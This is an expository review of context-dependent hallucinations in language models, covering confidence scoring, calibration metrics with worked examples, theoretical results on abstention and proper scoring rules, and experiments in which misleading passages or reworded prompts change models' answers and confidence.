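# Confidence Calibration and Prompt Optimisation Against Context-Dependent Hallucinations in Language Models

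## What a context-dependent hallucination is, and how confidence is scored

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, sometimes hallucinate, meaning they state things that are false or that their source material does not support. A hallucination is context-dependent when a model that answers a question correctly gets it wrong after the instructions, an attached document or the earlier conversation changes. The model often sounds just as sure of the wrong answer. Researchers have tried to limit the harm in two ways. One is to adjust the confidence score attached to an answer, a number from 0 to 1 meant to give the chance that the answer is correct. The other is to change the prompt, the text that goes into the model, either by hand or through prompt optimisation, an automatic search for a prompt that scores well on a chosen measure.

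A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every token that could come next, given all the text so far. The software picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. What the model learned in training is stored in its parameters, which stay fixed during use, so any other information has to come from the text. "Context" means everything the model is given besides the question: instructions, attached documents, worked examples and earlier turns of the conversation. The model processes context in the same calculation as the question, with no built-in step that checks it for truth or relevance. A document can therefore supply a fact that was missing from training, but a false or irrelevant sentence can also change the answer.

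### Three forms of the error

*Loki's Dance of Illusions* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) says that defining hallucination precisely "remains challenging". Papers also name its types inconsistently. *Siren's Song in the AI Ocean* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses "context-conflicting" for output that contradicts the model's own earlier output, as when an answer first names Adam Silver as head of the NBA and later names a predecessor. *A Survey on Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2023) uses "context inconsistency" for output that conflicts with a text the model was given. "Context-dependent hallucination" has no standard definition. The working definition here is a false or unsupported answer that appears because of the context, or despite a context that contains the right answer. It covers three forms.

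A context-dependent hallucination occurs when a model ignores or contradicts a supplied text, or adds a detail that the text doesn't contain. In an example from Huang and colleagues, the text places the source of the Nile in the Great Lakes region of central Africa, but the model's summary places it in the "mountain ranges of central Africa". Zhang and colleagues gave Llama 3.1 70B, an open model from Meta, some paragraphs about Steve Jobs and asked which Japanese temple Jobs's mentor had returned to. The model named a temple that the paragraphs never mentioned.

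A model may also adopt a falsehood from the context. *Knowledge Boundary of Large Language Models*, a 2024 survey, classifies this under "untruthful context" and includes cases where persuasion leads a model to abandon an initially correct answer. The survey classifies the underlying fact as "prompt-sensitive", meaning that at least one phrasing produces the right answer with a probability above some threshold and at least one other does not.

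A prompt can also cause a hallucination without containing anything false. A model may answer a question correctly under one wording of the prompt but not under another. Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues (2025), in *HACK*, measured how often this happens in three small open models. They asked each model trivia questions six times and kept the questions it got right every time. Then they placed a new, harmless prompt before the same questions, such as a request for accuracy or remarks from a hesitant user. Between about 4% and 14% of the answers became wrong, depending on the model, the question set and the prompt, and some of the errors came with high certainty. For example, Llama 3.1 8B had named the polar bear as Greenland's national animal, but it named the Arctic fox after an instruction to be "truthful and meticulously accurate". The new prompts also had one worked example instead of the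 original three, but neither change gave the model any reason to answer differently.

An irrelevant sentence can have the same effect. In *Stochastic Chameleons* (2025), a model that gave English as the original language of *A Hunting Accident* changed its answer to Italian when the question followed a sentence saying that Amilcare Ponchielli plays opera.

These failures matter for prompt design because a better prompt could in principle fix them. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) calls an error a "semantic illusion" if the same model, without further training, can answer the same or an equivalent question correctly. A "confabulation" is an error that no change at the time of use, including rewording the prompt, can correct, so the most a user can hope for is a low confidence score or a refusal.

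The literature usually divides hallucinations differently. Huang and colleagues separate factuality errors, which conflict with the world or cannot be checked against it, from faithfulness errors, which depart from the user's instructions or supplied text or contradict themselves. Context-dependent hallucinations include both kinds. *The Map of Misbelief* (2025) gives an example in which a supplied text dates Google's founding to 2001, but the model answers 1998, the true year. The answer is factual but unfaithful to the text, while 2001 would have been faithful but false.

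Whether a model should repeat an error in its context or correct it depends on what the user wants. Somebody summarising a witness statement needs what the statement contains, including its errors, while somebody asking a general question wants the correct answer. Benchmarks have to choose one standard. *FaithEval* (Ming, Purushwalkam and colleagues, 2025) counts departures from the supplied context as hallucinations even when the context is absurd, as in its title's example of a moon made of marshmallows. A model that adopts a falsehood from its context would pass such a test but fail a test of factual accuracy. An error that appears when a question is reworded is normally a factuality error, because there is no document to be faithful to.

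### Where a confidence score comes from

Researchers get confidence scores from three places, and what they can use depends largely on what the model's owner lets them see.

Token probability is the most direct. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each conditional on the context, the question and the tokens before it:

p(y | x) = p(y₁ | x) × p(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × p(y_T | x, y₁, …, y_T−1)

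Here x is everything the model reads and y₁ to y_T are the tokens of the answer. The product measures how likely the model is to generate that exact wording, which only indirectly reflects whether the answer is true. A long answer gets a small product even when it is right, and when a correct answer can be phrased in several ways, the probability is split among them. Some studies therefore ask the model a follow-up question instead. Matta, Naphade and Zou (2026), in *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models*, have the model judge its answer "True" or "False" and use P(True) / (P(True) + P(False)) as the confidence.

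Either version needs the model's token probabilities. Anyone running an open model has these, but customers of commercial services often do not. According to *Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Hsiao, 2026), as of March 2026 Anthropic's Claude models had never returned token probabilities, and Google's Gemini had stopped returning them with version 3.0 Pro. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 returned them only in some configurations, and for at most five candidate tokens, compared with twenty for GPT-4o.

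Sampling agreement needs only the model's text output. The software usually picks each token partly at random, so the same prompt can produce different answers on different runs. The method runs the prompt k times, groups the answers that mean the same, and scores confidence in an answer as the share of runs that gave it. If 12 of 16 runs give the same answer, it scores 0.75. This takes k runs instead of one. It also assumes, as Matta and colleagues point out, that variation between the answers reflects real uncertainty about the facts, which it may not. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* reports that an open model, asked three times for one researcher's birthday, gave three incorrect answers. A misleading document could also pull every run towards the same wrong answer.

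Verbalised confidence is simpler still. The prompt asks the model to write down how sure it is, usually from 0 to 100, so the method works with any model that returns text. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) counts it as a single run, the same as token probability, but generating the extra words takes some compute. *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification* (Merdjanovska, Zaidan and Rücklé, 2026) puts the total at 1.7 times the compute of a bare answer, compared with 4 times for four samples. The written scores also cluster around a few values. When Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba, labelled a set of film-review sentences as positive or negative, it used eight different values across the whole set, and more than half of its scores were exactly 95%.

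None of the three sources of confidence is best in every setting. On short factual questions, Matta and colleagues found that agreement among 16 samples separated right from wrong answers far better than the alternatives did. Merdjanovska and colleagues found that agreement among four samples separated them worst on classification tasks. The two studies used different tasks, models and sample counts, so their results do not contradict each other, but they suggest that a ranking from one setting may not hold in another.

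The context can also change the confidence score. When Matta and colleagues paraphrased a question, sampling agreement shifted by 0.16 on average. Verbalised confidence hardly changed, but that was because the model reported near-certainty almost every time.

### Measuring the scores on ten answers

Suppose a model answers ten questions. Five answers have a confidence of 0.9, and three are right. The other five have a confidence of 0.5, and two are right.

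Calibration is how closely a model's confidence matches its accuracy. If a model is well calibrated, about 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence are right. The expected calibration error (ECE) measures the mismatch, and the best score is zero. To calculate it, answers are sorted into groups with similar confidence. The ECE is the average gap between confidence and accuracy across the groups, weighted by group size. In the example, the upper group has a gap of 0.9 − 0.6 = 0.3 and the lower group has a gap of 0.5 − 0.4 = 0.1. Each group holds half the answers, so the ECE is 0.20.

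The Brier score is the mean squared difference between the confidence in each answer and its outcome, where the outcome is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower is better. A right answer at 0.9 confidence adds 0.01 to the sum, a wrong answer at 0.9 adds 0.81, and any answer at 0.5 adds 0.25. For ten answers, with three right at 0.9, two wrong at 0.9 and five at 0.5, the sum is 3 × 0.01 + 2 × 0.81 + 5 × 0.25 = 2.90, so the Brier score is 0.29. The two wrong answers at 0.9 account for more than half of it.

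AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) depends only on the order of the confidence scores. It is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. A value of 1 means perfect separation, and 0.5 is no better than chance. Five right and five wrong answers make 25 pairs. The right answer has higher confidence in 9 pairs, equal confidence in 12 and lower confidence in 4, so the AUROC is (9 + 12/2) / 25 = 0.60.

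Replacing 0.9 with 0.6 and 0.5 with 0.4 is a simple form of recalibration, which maps raw scores to corrected ones using answers already marked right or wrong. The ECE falls to 0 and the Brier score to 0.24. AUROC stays at 0.60 because the upper group still has the higher score and the same five answers are still wrong. The ECE of 0 also overstates how well the mapping works, because the mapping was fitted on the same answers used to test it. A fair test fits the mapping on one set of answers and scores it on another.

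Even a genuine ECE of 0 applies only to the mix of questions it was computed on. Matta and colleagues stress that a confidence score can match accuracy across a whole test set but be far off on parts of it. Suppose the three right answers in the upper group came from clean prompts and the two wrong ones from prompts with a misleading document attached. Then 0.6 is too low for the clean prompts and much too high for the others, but the ECE is still 0 because it pools them. This is a serious weakness in the measure for errors that depend on context.

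Agnimo, Korba and colleagues (2026) tested 46 ways of scoring uncertainty on three open models in *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* On answers that human readers had checked against a supplied text, most methods had an AUROC not far above 0.5. For one model, Llama 2 13B, counting the tokens in the answer gave an AUROC of 0.75, compared with 0.69 for the best uncertainty score. Longer answers had more room for an unsupported claim. A confidence score that is less accurate than answer length is hard to defend, though these models date from 2023 and newer ones may behave differently.

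### Withholding answers, and the base-rate test

A system can use confidence to decide when to abstain, which means declining to answer, for example with "I don't know". Coverage is the share of questions the model answers, and the false-answer rate is the share of those answers that are wrong. If the model in the example answers everything, coverage is 100% and the false-answer rate is 50%. If it answers only the upper group, it avoids three wrong answers but loses two right ones, so coverage drops to 50% and the false-answer rate to 40%.

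Recalibration does not change which answers are in the upper group, so the same trade-off is available before and after it, but it does change what a fixed cut-off means. Under the raw scores, a hospital that accepts only answers with a confidence of at least 0.7 would have received five answers, two of them wrong. Under the corrected scores it would receive none, which is appropriate because neither group is right 70% of the time.

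When confidence scores cluster on a few values, there are few possible thresholds for rejecting answers. In the film-review test, Merdjanovska and colleagues could reach 97.9% accuracy by rejecting 23.6% of the answers, but had to reject 39.7% to exceed 98% because no threshold lay in between. When they weighted each digit of the written confidence by its token probability, they could exceed 98% by rejecting 28.1%. This method requires token probabilities, which many commercial services withhold.

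A low calibration error can be worth very little. Let a be the model's overall accuracy, and give every answer the confidence a. As Matta and colleagues point out, this constant score is perfectly calibrated and cannot tell a reliable answer from a lucky one. Its Brier score is easy to work out. A fraction a of the answers is right and contributes (1 − a)² each, while the remaining 1 − a is wrong and contributes a² each:

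a(1 − a)² + (1 − a)a² = a(1 − a)

To pass the base-rate test, any score presented as informative about individual answers must be below that value. In the example, a is 0.5, so the threshold is 0.25.

| Confidence given to the ten answers | ECE | Brier score | AUROC | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw: 0.9 and 0.5 | 0.20 | 0.29 | 0.60 | 5 |
| Recalibrated: 0.6 and 0.4 | 0 | 0.24 | 0.60 | 5 |
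| Base rate: 0.5 for every answer | 0 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 5 |

The raw scores fail the test, because assigning 50% confidence to every answer would have given a better Brier score. The recalibrated scores pass by 0.01, about what you would expect from an AUROC of 0.60. The threshold also depends on the model's accuracy. For a model that is right 90% of the time, the threshold is 0.09, so a Brier score of 0.10 would fail even though it looks excellent beside the figures in the table.

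### Three different aims

Reducing wrong answers, scoring confidence more accurately and withholding answers are separate goals, and a method can achieve one without the others. A prompt that gets the model to use the right line of a document turns a wrong answer into a right one. Recalibration changes the confidence scores but not the answers. Abstention withholds answers, ideally the wrong ones. *I-CALM* (Zong, Li and colleagues, 2026) aims to get models to abstain when they are likely to be wrong while keeping the correct answers.

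Headline figures can easily obscure the difference between these goals. Suppose a new prompt corrects one of the five errors in the example and the model still answers all ten questions. Four of the ten answers are now wrong, a false-answer rate of 40%. If the model instead answers only the upper group, two of its five answers are wrong, which is also 40%. But the user gets six correct answers in the first case and only three in the second.

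## What mathematics says about confidence, abstention and repeated prompts

Mathematical results about hallucination hold for any model that meets their assumptions. Those below cover where errors come from, when answering is worth the risk, which scores reward honest confidence, and how much repeating a prompt can help.

### Errors from error-free training text

Companies train a language model in two stages. Pretraining fits the model to a huge collection of text, producing a base model, and post-training turns the base model into an assistant. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) proved in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* that pretraining leads to errors even if every training text is true. They first gave the argument in a 2025 preprint, *Why Language Models Hallucinate*.

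The proof links generating text to classifying it. Take a finite set of plausible texts and divide it into valid texts V and errors E. Now build a test in which half the items are valid texts, drawn from the same source as the training data, and half are errors picked at random. The task is to label each item as valid or not. Any language model can do this: label a text valid if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of errors in the set. Then

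rate of generated errors ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − |V|/|E| − δ

The last term, δ, measures calibration as the difference between the share of the model's output above the cut-off and the share of the source's text above it.

The classifier can accept an error or reject a valid text. An accepted error has a weight of 1/(2|E|) in the test, but the model generates it with a probability above 1/|E|, more than twice that weight. If the rejected valid texts make up a share b of the source, they make up b/2 of the test. The model generates text from below the cut-off at least b − δ of the time. Valid texts below the cut-off have a total probability of at most |V|/|E|, because there are at most |V| of them and each has a probability of at most 1/|E|. The rest of the text generated below the cut-off must be errors, and adding the two parts gives the inequality.

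Suppose the training data omits somebody's birthday, and the model gives each of the 365 dates the same probability. Of these dates, 364 are wrong, so the cut-off is 1/364 and every date falls below it. The classifier therefore rejects every date and is wrong on half the test, and δ is 0 because nothing lies above the cut-off. The bound is 2 × 0.5 − 1/364, or 99.7%. The model's actual error rate is 364/365, also 99.7%.

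For facts with no pattern to learn, the bound depends on how many appear exactly once in the training data. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) had already shown this for a simpler setting without prompts or abstention. The intuition is that if many facts appear only once, many others probably never appear. In an example from Kalai and colleagues that leaves out the correction terms, if 20% of birthday facts appear once, a base model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. With those terms included, but before subtracting δ, the theorem guarantees about 19% for a billion training examples and only about 8% for a million. The theorem also assumes that users ask about facts in the same proportions as the training data mention them.

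These proofs cover only base models. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* points out that a question-and-answer database with a calculator would never hallucinate if it said "I don't know" to everything else. Such a system would have a large δ.

These results also apply more to missing knowledge than to misused context. The example closest to misused context is a trigram model, an old design that predicts each word from the previous two. It has to complete "She lost it and was completely out of" and the same sentence beginning with "He", choosing between "her mind" and "his mind". The first word determines the answer, but the model reads only "out of". Kalai and colleagues prove that it must be wrong at least half the time if the two sentences are equally common. Modern models read far more text, so this explains an error only where something in their design hides the relevant information. Spelling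 may be one such case. DeepSeek-V3, which processes chunks of words rather than letters, counted two or three Ds in "DEEPSEEK" in ten trials. DeepSeek-R1, which spelled the word out first, correctly counted one.

### Two meanings of calibration

The δ in the theorem concerns the probabilities a model gives to texts. Pretraining tends to keep δ small because, if it were not zero, scaling all the probabilities above the cut-off up or down together would reduce the training loss, which is the average of −log(probability) over the training texts. Post-training has other objectives and can increase δ. OpenAI's plots for GPT-4, reprinted in the preprint, show good calibration on multiple-choice questions before reinforcement learning (training by reward) and worse calibration after.

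A model's stated confidence is separate from the probabilities it assigns to its answers. The model that spreads its probability evenly over 365 birthdays has a δ of 0. Its expected calibration error would be about 0.95 if it wrote "95% sure" after each date and close to 0 if it wrote "0.3% sure", but the dates would be wrong equally often in both cases. So the claim that calibrated models must hallucinate is not a reason to avoid asking a model for calibrated confidence scores.

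### The price of a guess

Most benchmarks give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else, including abstaining. A guess with probability p of being right scores p points on average, so guessing scores better than abstaining whenever p is above 0.

Penalising errors can reverse a ranking. On SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, Kalai and colleagues found that OpenAI's o4-mini got 20.6% right and 76.8% wrong. GPT-5-mini got 16.0% right and 20.8% wrong, and abstained on the rest. o4-mini ranks higher on accuracy, but if each correct answer earns a point and each error loses one, o4-mini scores −56 per 100 questions and GPT-5-mini scores −5.

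The proof shows that the incentive exists. Whether it explains why chatbots still hallucinate depends on how companies train and select models. Kalai and colleagues found that nine of the ten influential benchmarks they reviewed used right-or-wrong grading, which makes the explanation plausible, but they did not test it by training models under different grading schemes.

Their remedy is to put the scoring rule in the prompt. The preprint suggests an instruction to answer only if more than t confident, with 1 point for a right answer, 0 for "I don't know" and a penalty of t/(1 − t) for an error. The expected score for answering is

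p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) = (p − t)/(1 − t)

which is positive exactly when p is greater than t. For t = 0.75 the penalty is 0.75/0.25 = 3. An answer with an 80% chance of being right earns 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 on average, so it is worth giving. At 70% it earns 0.7 − 0.3 × 3 = −0.2, so abstaining is better, and at 75% the two are equal. (The preprint prints a penalty of 2 for this target, which is a slip: 2 corresponds to a target of two thirds.) Paying t points for abstaining and nothing for an error leads to the same decisions.

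Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, credits the decision rule to a 1970 paper by C. K. Chow on when a classifier should abstain. Kalai and colleagues add the idea of telling the model the stakes, so that the same model can guess in a quiz and abstain in a clinic.

The rule depends on an accurate estimate of p. In the ten-answer example from the previous section, five answers had a confidence of 0.9 and three of them were right. With a target of 0.75, a model using the raw scores would give all five answers and get 3 − 2 × 3 = −3 points. With the recalibrated scores of 0.6 and 0.4, it would abstain on all ten questions and get 0.

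### Scores that reward honest confidence

A scoring rule is proper if reporting the true probability gives the best expected score, and strictly proper if no other report does as well. The Brier score is strictly proper. Suppose an answer has a probability p of being right and the model reports q. The expected Brier score is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p)

The second term does not depend on the report. The first is 0 when q = p and positive otherwise, so overstating or understating confidence makes the score worse.

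The logarithmic score is −ln q for a right answer and −ln(1 − q) for a wrong one, and again lower is better. Its expected value is −p ln q − (1 − p) ln(1 − q), and the slope of that with respect to q is

(q − p) / (q(1 − q))

The slope is negative when q is below p and positive when q is above p, so the minimum is at q = p. The penalty for a wrong answer at 100% confidence is 1 under the Brier score and infinite under the logarithmic score.

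Some reasonable-looking scores lack this property. The table gives the expected loss for an answer with a 70% chance of being right. In the last column, the loss is the absolute difference between the reported confidence and the outcome.

| Reported confidence | Brier | Logarithmic | Plain distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| 0.7 | 0.21 | 0.61 | 0.42 |
| 0.9 | 0.25 | 0.76 | 0.34 |
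| 1.0 | 0.30 | infinite | 0.30 |

Plain distance rewards a claim of total certainty. A training method or prompt search that used it would push confidence towards 0 and 1.

Moon notes that proper scoring rules are mixtures of threshold scores, and the Brier score is an example. Multiplying the payoffs for a target t by 1 − t gives a right answer 1 − t points and an error −t. A model that reports confidence q answers whenever the target is below q. Its average score over all targets from 0 to 1 is q − q²/2 if it is right and −q²/2 if it is wrong. Subtracting twice that average from 1 for a right answer, or from 0 for a wrong one, gives the Brier score, which is (1 − q)² or q² respectively. A good Brier score therefore reflects decisions across all targets, so confidence can still be poor around the target that a particular hospital or law firm cares about.

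Proper scores reward honest confidence in an answer, even when the answer is wrong. A model that always answered wrongly and always reported 0% confidence would have a perfect Brier score. Kalai and colleagues raise the same objection to using calibration error as a measure of hallucination. Anyone searching for prompts with the best Brier score also has to check accuracy.

### Why recalibration leaves AUROC alone

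AUROC depends only on whether each right answer's confidence is higher than, lower than or equal to each wrong answer's. If g is a strictly increasing function, then g(a) is greater than g(b) whenever a is greater than b, and g(a) equals g(b) whenever a equals b. Replacing every confidence score c with g(c) therefore preserves every order and tie, so AUROC does not change.

The proof holds only if g is strictly increasing. A function that maps different scores to the same value creates ties, which can raise or lower AUROC. In the ten-answer example, mapping both 0.9 and 0.5 to 0.5 lowers AUROC from 0.60 to 0.50.

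The proof also requires the same function to be applied to every answer. Suppose, as in the previous section, that the three right answers at 0.9 came from clean prompts and the two wrong ones from prompts with a misleading document. A method with access to the document might keep 0.9 for the clean prompts and assign 0.1 to the two with the misleading document. If the lower group moves to 0.4, the right answer has higher confidence in 19 of the 25 pairs and ties in the other 6, so AUROC rises to 0.88. For errors that depend on context, the proof's most useful result is that rescaling a single confidence score will not separate them from right answers, but adding information about the context might.

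### Repeating the prompt

Rautenberg and Schippkus (2026), in *Probabilistic Guarantees for Reducing Contextual Hallucinations in LLMs*, study errors that contradict or ignore information in the prompt. They restrict themselves to tasks with a fixed input and a definite right answer, such as finding a particular word in a text. The method runs the same prompt N times, each in a fresh context, so that no run can see another's answer. If each run is right with probability p, independently of the rest, the chance that all N are wrong is

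(1 − p)^N

For p = 0.33, the chance that ten independent runs are all wrong is 1.8%. At least one answer is therefore very likely to be right, but picking one at random is no better than running the prompt once, so a method is needed to identify a right answer.

Rautenberg and Schippkus use a second set of model calls as judges. Let r be the probability that a judge accepts a right answer and w the probability that it accepts a wrong one. The chance that it accepts none of the N answers is

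(1 − (pr + (1 − p)w))^N

"Pipeline failure" is a misleading name for the judge rejecting every answer, because accepting a wrong answer then counts as success. In the paper's tests, the judge accepts a correct answer with probability r = 0.75 and a wrong one with probability w = 0.25. If each of ten runs is correct with probability p = 0.33, the chance of pipeline failure is 0.5%, which is lower than the 1.8% chance that all ten answers are wrong. Of the answers that this judge accepts, 40% are wrong.

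To remove those, K further judges vote on each accepted answer, and the method picks at random from the answers that win a majority. If R and W are the chances that a right and a wrong answer win the vote, the chance that the final choice is wrong is

(1 − p)wW / (prR + (1 − p)wW)

When w is below ½ and the votes are independent, W is at most e^(−2K(½ − w)²), so it shrinks exponentially as K grows. With 17 judges, W is about 1.2%, and the chance of a wrong final answer falls from 40% to 0.8%. In about 6% of cases no answer passes and the system has to abstain. The procedure takes around 90 model calls per question.

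The tests used Qwen3-4B, a small open model, which was right 33%, 46% and 59% of the time on three tasks such as returning the sixth word of a sentence. Over 10,000 runs of the whole procedure, both rates followed the formulas. However, the judges were simulated by a program that took the correct verdict and flipped it at random a quarter of the time, so the votes were independent by design. A real judge might reject three quarters of wrong answers every time and accept the remaining quarter every time, because those look convincing. Its w would also be 0.25, but extra votes would not remove any of the errors.

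The same problem affects repeated answers. If a model has a 20% chance of error on a particular input, independently on each run, three runs all fail in 0.2³ = 0.8% of cases. Suppose instead that the model is always right on 80% of inputs and always wrong on the other 20%. Its accuracy on a single run per input is still 80%, but it never answers the second group correctly, however many runs it gets. Real sets of questions probably fall between these extremes. If p is the chance of a correct answer on one run, the chance that all N runs fail is (1 − p)^N. This function is convex in p, so its average over a set of inputs is never lower than its value at the average p. Using a benchmark's overall accuracy as p therefore underestimates how often repeated runs all fail when some inputs are harder than others.

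Rautenberg and Schippkus assume that p is above 0, which excludes inputs the model never answers correctly, and their guarantee applies to one input at a time. Some context-dependent errors may well break that assumption, since models can repeat a wrong answer with near certainty. In those cases, a different prompt might raise p, but rerunning the same prompt does not.

### What only experiments can settle

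All the results about abstention and honest reporting assume an agent that has an estimate of p and acts on it. According to Moon, a model can follow a stated target only if it can abstain, compares the target with its probability of being right, and has a usable estimate of that probability. No theorem guarantees any of these conditions for a real model. In tests of stated payoffs, four leading models abstained more as the target rose, while small open models barely changed their behaviour.

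The mathematics also does not imply that a model's confidence falls when a misleading document makes its answer less reliable. If accuracy drops from 90% to 30% and confidence stays at 0.9, a confidence target of 0.75 prevents none of the errors, and the model loses an average of 1.8 points per question.

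## Experiments that change the context and keep the question

Researchers ask a model the same questions in different contexts and compare its answers and confidence, to test whether confidence falls when the context makes an answer less reliable. In several of these experiments, misleading text turned correct answers into wrong ones while the model's confidence stayed the same or rose.

### Misleading passages and falling uncertainty

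In *Can LLMs Detect Their Confabulations?*, Zhou, Medina and Chawla (2026) used 2,000 questions from HotpotQA, which require combining facts from several Wikipedia articles, and 1,000 from Natural Questions, which collects real Google searches. They asked each question with no passage, with a correct passage, and with a misleading passage written by GPT-4.1 mini. Three open models (Qwen2.5-7B, Gemma 3 12B and the Arabic-centred Fanar 1 9B) answered each question 15 times in each condition, and GPT-4.1 mini graded the answers. The share of right answers per question moved towards 100% with correct passages and towards zero with misleading ones.

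Their uncertainty measure uses logits, the raw scores a model gives to possible next tokens before converting them into probabilities. Zhou and colleagues treat a logit as an amount of evidence. If the K highest logits are a₁ to a_K, the uncertainty at that token is

K / ((a₁ + 1) + … + (a_K + 1))

so higher logits mean lower uncertainty. In their opening example, Qwen2.5-7B has to name the president of the United States. Without a passage it answers Joe Biden, which was correct when its training ended, and its two highest logits are 30.62 and 25.87. Taking K = 2 to keep the arithmetic short, the uncertainty is 2/(31.62 + 26.87) = 0.034. After a sentence saying that "Oliver Trump" won the 2024 election, the logits rise to 45.28 and 32.04, the uncertainty falls to 0.025, and the model names Oliver Trump. A neutral request to think about who won gives 0.043 and the answer "I don't know".

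The important cases are questions that a model mostly answered correctly without a passage and mostly incorrectly with a misleading one. Uncertainty should rise on these questions if it is to be a useful warning signal, but it fell for Qwen and Gemma and hardly changed on average for Fanar. For all three models, the values clustered more tightly at the low end. Zhou and colleagues also tested gpt-oss-20B, a newer open model from OpenAI, and found that its uncertainty stayed about the same. They interpret this as a sign of better calibration, but uncertainty would have to rise for a threshold to flag these errors.

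There are two reasons for caution. First, lower uncertainty on this measure does not necessarily mean a higher token probability, because adding the same amount to every logit lowers the measure but leaves the probabilities unchanged. In the no-passage example, adding 20 to both logits lowers it from 0.034 to 0.020. Second, the prompts differed. When there was a passage, the prompt told the model to answer only from the sources, so a model that repeated a false passage was following instructions. It may have been confident about what the passage said rather than about what was true.

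Extra context can also raise a model's stated confidence. In *Reasoning Shift* (2026), a model rated its confidence in the same partly finished reasoning, either with the problem alone or with extra context around it. Its ratings were lower on average when it saw the problem alone.

Wang, Chu and colleagues (2026), in *MisleadQA*, measured how often misleading passages lead models to wrong answers. They wrote 959 multiple-choice questions with an option to abstain, and tested six open models with between 8 and 32 billion parameters on the questions that each had answered correctly without a passage. A false passage moved the models to the wrong answer it supported in 75.4% of cases. A true passage about something slightly different, such as California's minimum wage in 2016 when the question is about 2015, did so in 29.3%. This was partly because the models failed to recognise that the passage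 did not apply. In a separate task, they identified only 62.4% of the true but inapplicable passages as inapplicable, and even when they did, they chose the wrong answer 20.3% of the time. A model counted as knowing an answer if it chose correctly once from five options, so some of the "known" questions were probably lucky guesses.

Stronger models are still misled by context. *When Context Misleads* (2026) measured how often leading commercial models stick to the facts when the context suggests otherwise. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 55.08%, and the others scored between 13.56% (Gemini 3.5 Flash) and 44.78%. Within Alibaba's Qwen3 family, larger base models were generally better at learning from examples in the prompt but worse at resisting misleading ones. Worked examples caused most of the errors.

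### High certainty on questions the model can answer

A model may be sure of a wrong answer because it learned a falsehood in training. To rule this out, researchers have to show that the model can produce the right answer. *HACK* (Simhi and colleagues) did this by requiring six right answers out of six. An earlier study, *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* (Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues, 2025), used the same test of knowledge with two prompts. One imitated a child asking for help with a school project. The other, which contained deliberate spelling mistakes, described two students, Alice and Bob, taking a test on which half marks were enough.

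Six right answers do not prove that the knowledge is stored in the model, so *HACK* also tests the model with steering. It averages the model's internal activations over right answers and over wrong ones, then adds a multiple of the difference to the activations while the model is answering. This gives the model no new facts, so it should help mainly where the model already has them. Steering corrected 13% to 21% of the errors on questions that the models had got right six times, compared with 5% to 7% on questions they had always got wrong. The gap supports the classification, although steering left most errors of both kinds uncorrected.

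Both studies measured certainty in three ways:

- the probability of the first token of the answer
- the gap between the probabilities of the two likeliest first tokens
- semantic entropy, which groups repeated answers by meaning and measures how widely they spread across the groups

*Trust Me, I'm Wrong* and *HACK* then set a cut-off for "certain" that minimised the total of wrong answers above it and right answers below it, using equal numbers of right and wrong answers. In *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, between 10% and 40% of the errors were above the cut-off. In *HACK*, the range was 9% to 43%, depending on the model, the questions and the measure.

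These percentages are shares of the errors, which are themselves a minority of the answers. On Natural Questions, ordinary-looking prompts led Mistral 7B to answer incorrectly about 9% of the questions it knew, and about 40% of such errors had a high first-token probability. These high-probability errors therefore affected roughly 4% of the questions the model could answer. That rate would matter in a clinic, but it is much lower than a reader might assume from the 43% figure alone.

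"High certainty" also covers a wide range. Among the examples in *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, an answer from the base version of Gemma counts as certain at a probability of 0.31, which any sensible threshold would reject. Models trained further to follow instructions, which are closer to what the public uses, are more certain of their errors. About a fifth of the errors from the base version of Mistral 7B had a probability of at least 0.5, whereas about a fifth of those from its instruction-tuned version had at least 0.9. Gemma 2 with 27 billion parameters was as certain of its errors as the version with 9 billion, or slightly more so.

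Automatic grading probably inflates these figures somewhat. Both studies mark answers by comparing them with a stored answer, and two of the six errors that *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* prints as examples are doubtful. Asked for the measure of the number of different species in an area, Gemma changed its answer from "biodiversity" to "species richness", which is arguably better. Asked who played the mother in *Lost in Space*, it changed from June Lockhart, who was in the original series, to Molly Parker, who was in the 2018 remake. Other examples are plainly wrong, such as the claim, at a probability of 0.99, that J.K. Rowling published one of the Harry Potter books. However, *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* filtered out synonyms and near-matches, which removed 10% to 45% of the apparent errors, and a manual check of 40 errors in *HACK* found only one that the grader had treated too strictly.

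When the certainty of right and wrong answers overlaps, any cut-off leaves some errors on the wrong side, so some confident errors are expected. Simhi and colleagues therefore checked whether the same questions produced them under different prompts. For the instruction-tuned Mistral on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, 36% of the questions that produced high-probability errors under either the child prompt or the Alice and Bob prompt did so under both. The overlap between random sets of errors of the same size was 8%. Something about particular questions makes confident errors likely, but part of the overlap may come from the question sets, since ambiguous questions such as the one about *Lost in Space* would also appear in both sets of errors.

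### Which methods detect the confident errors

Simhi and colleagues tested several defences on the high-certainty errors. In *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, methods that withhold an answer when certainty is low missed many of them, and sampling agreement performed worst. This was partly to be expected, since the researchers had selected the errors for their high certainty. *HACK* offers a more informative comparison because it includes methods that do not depend on certainty. Prompts, including one that asked the model to reflect on its answer, caught the smallest share of errors, certainty-based methods caught more, and probes caught the most.

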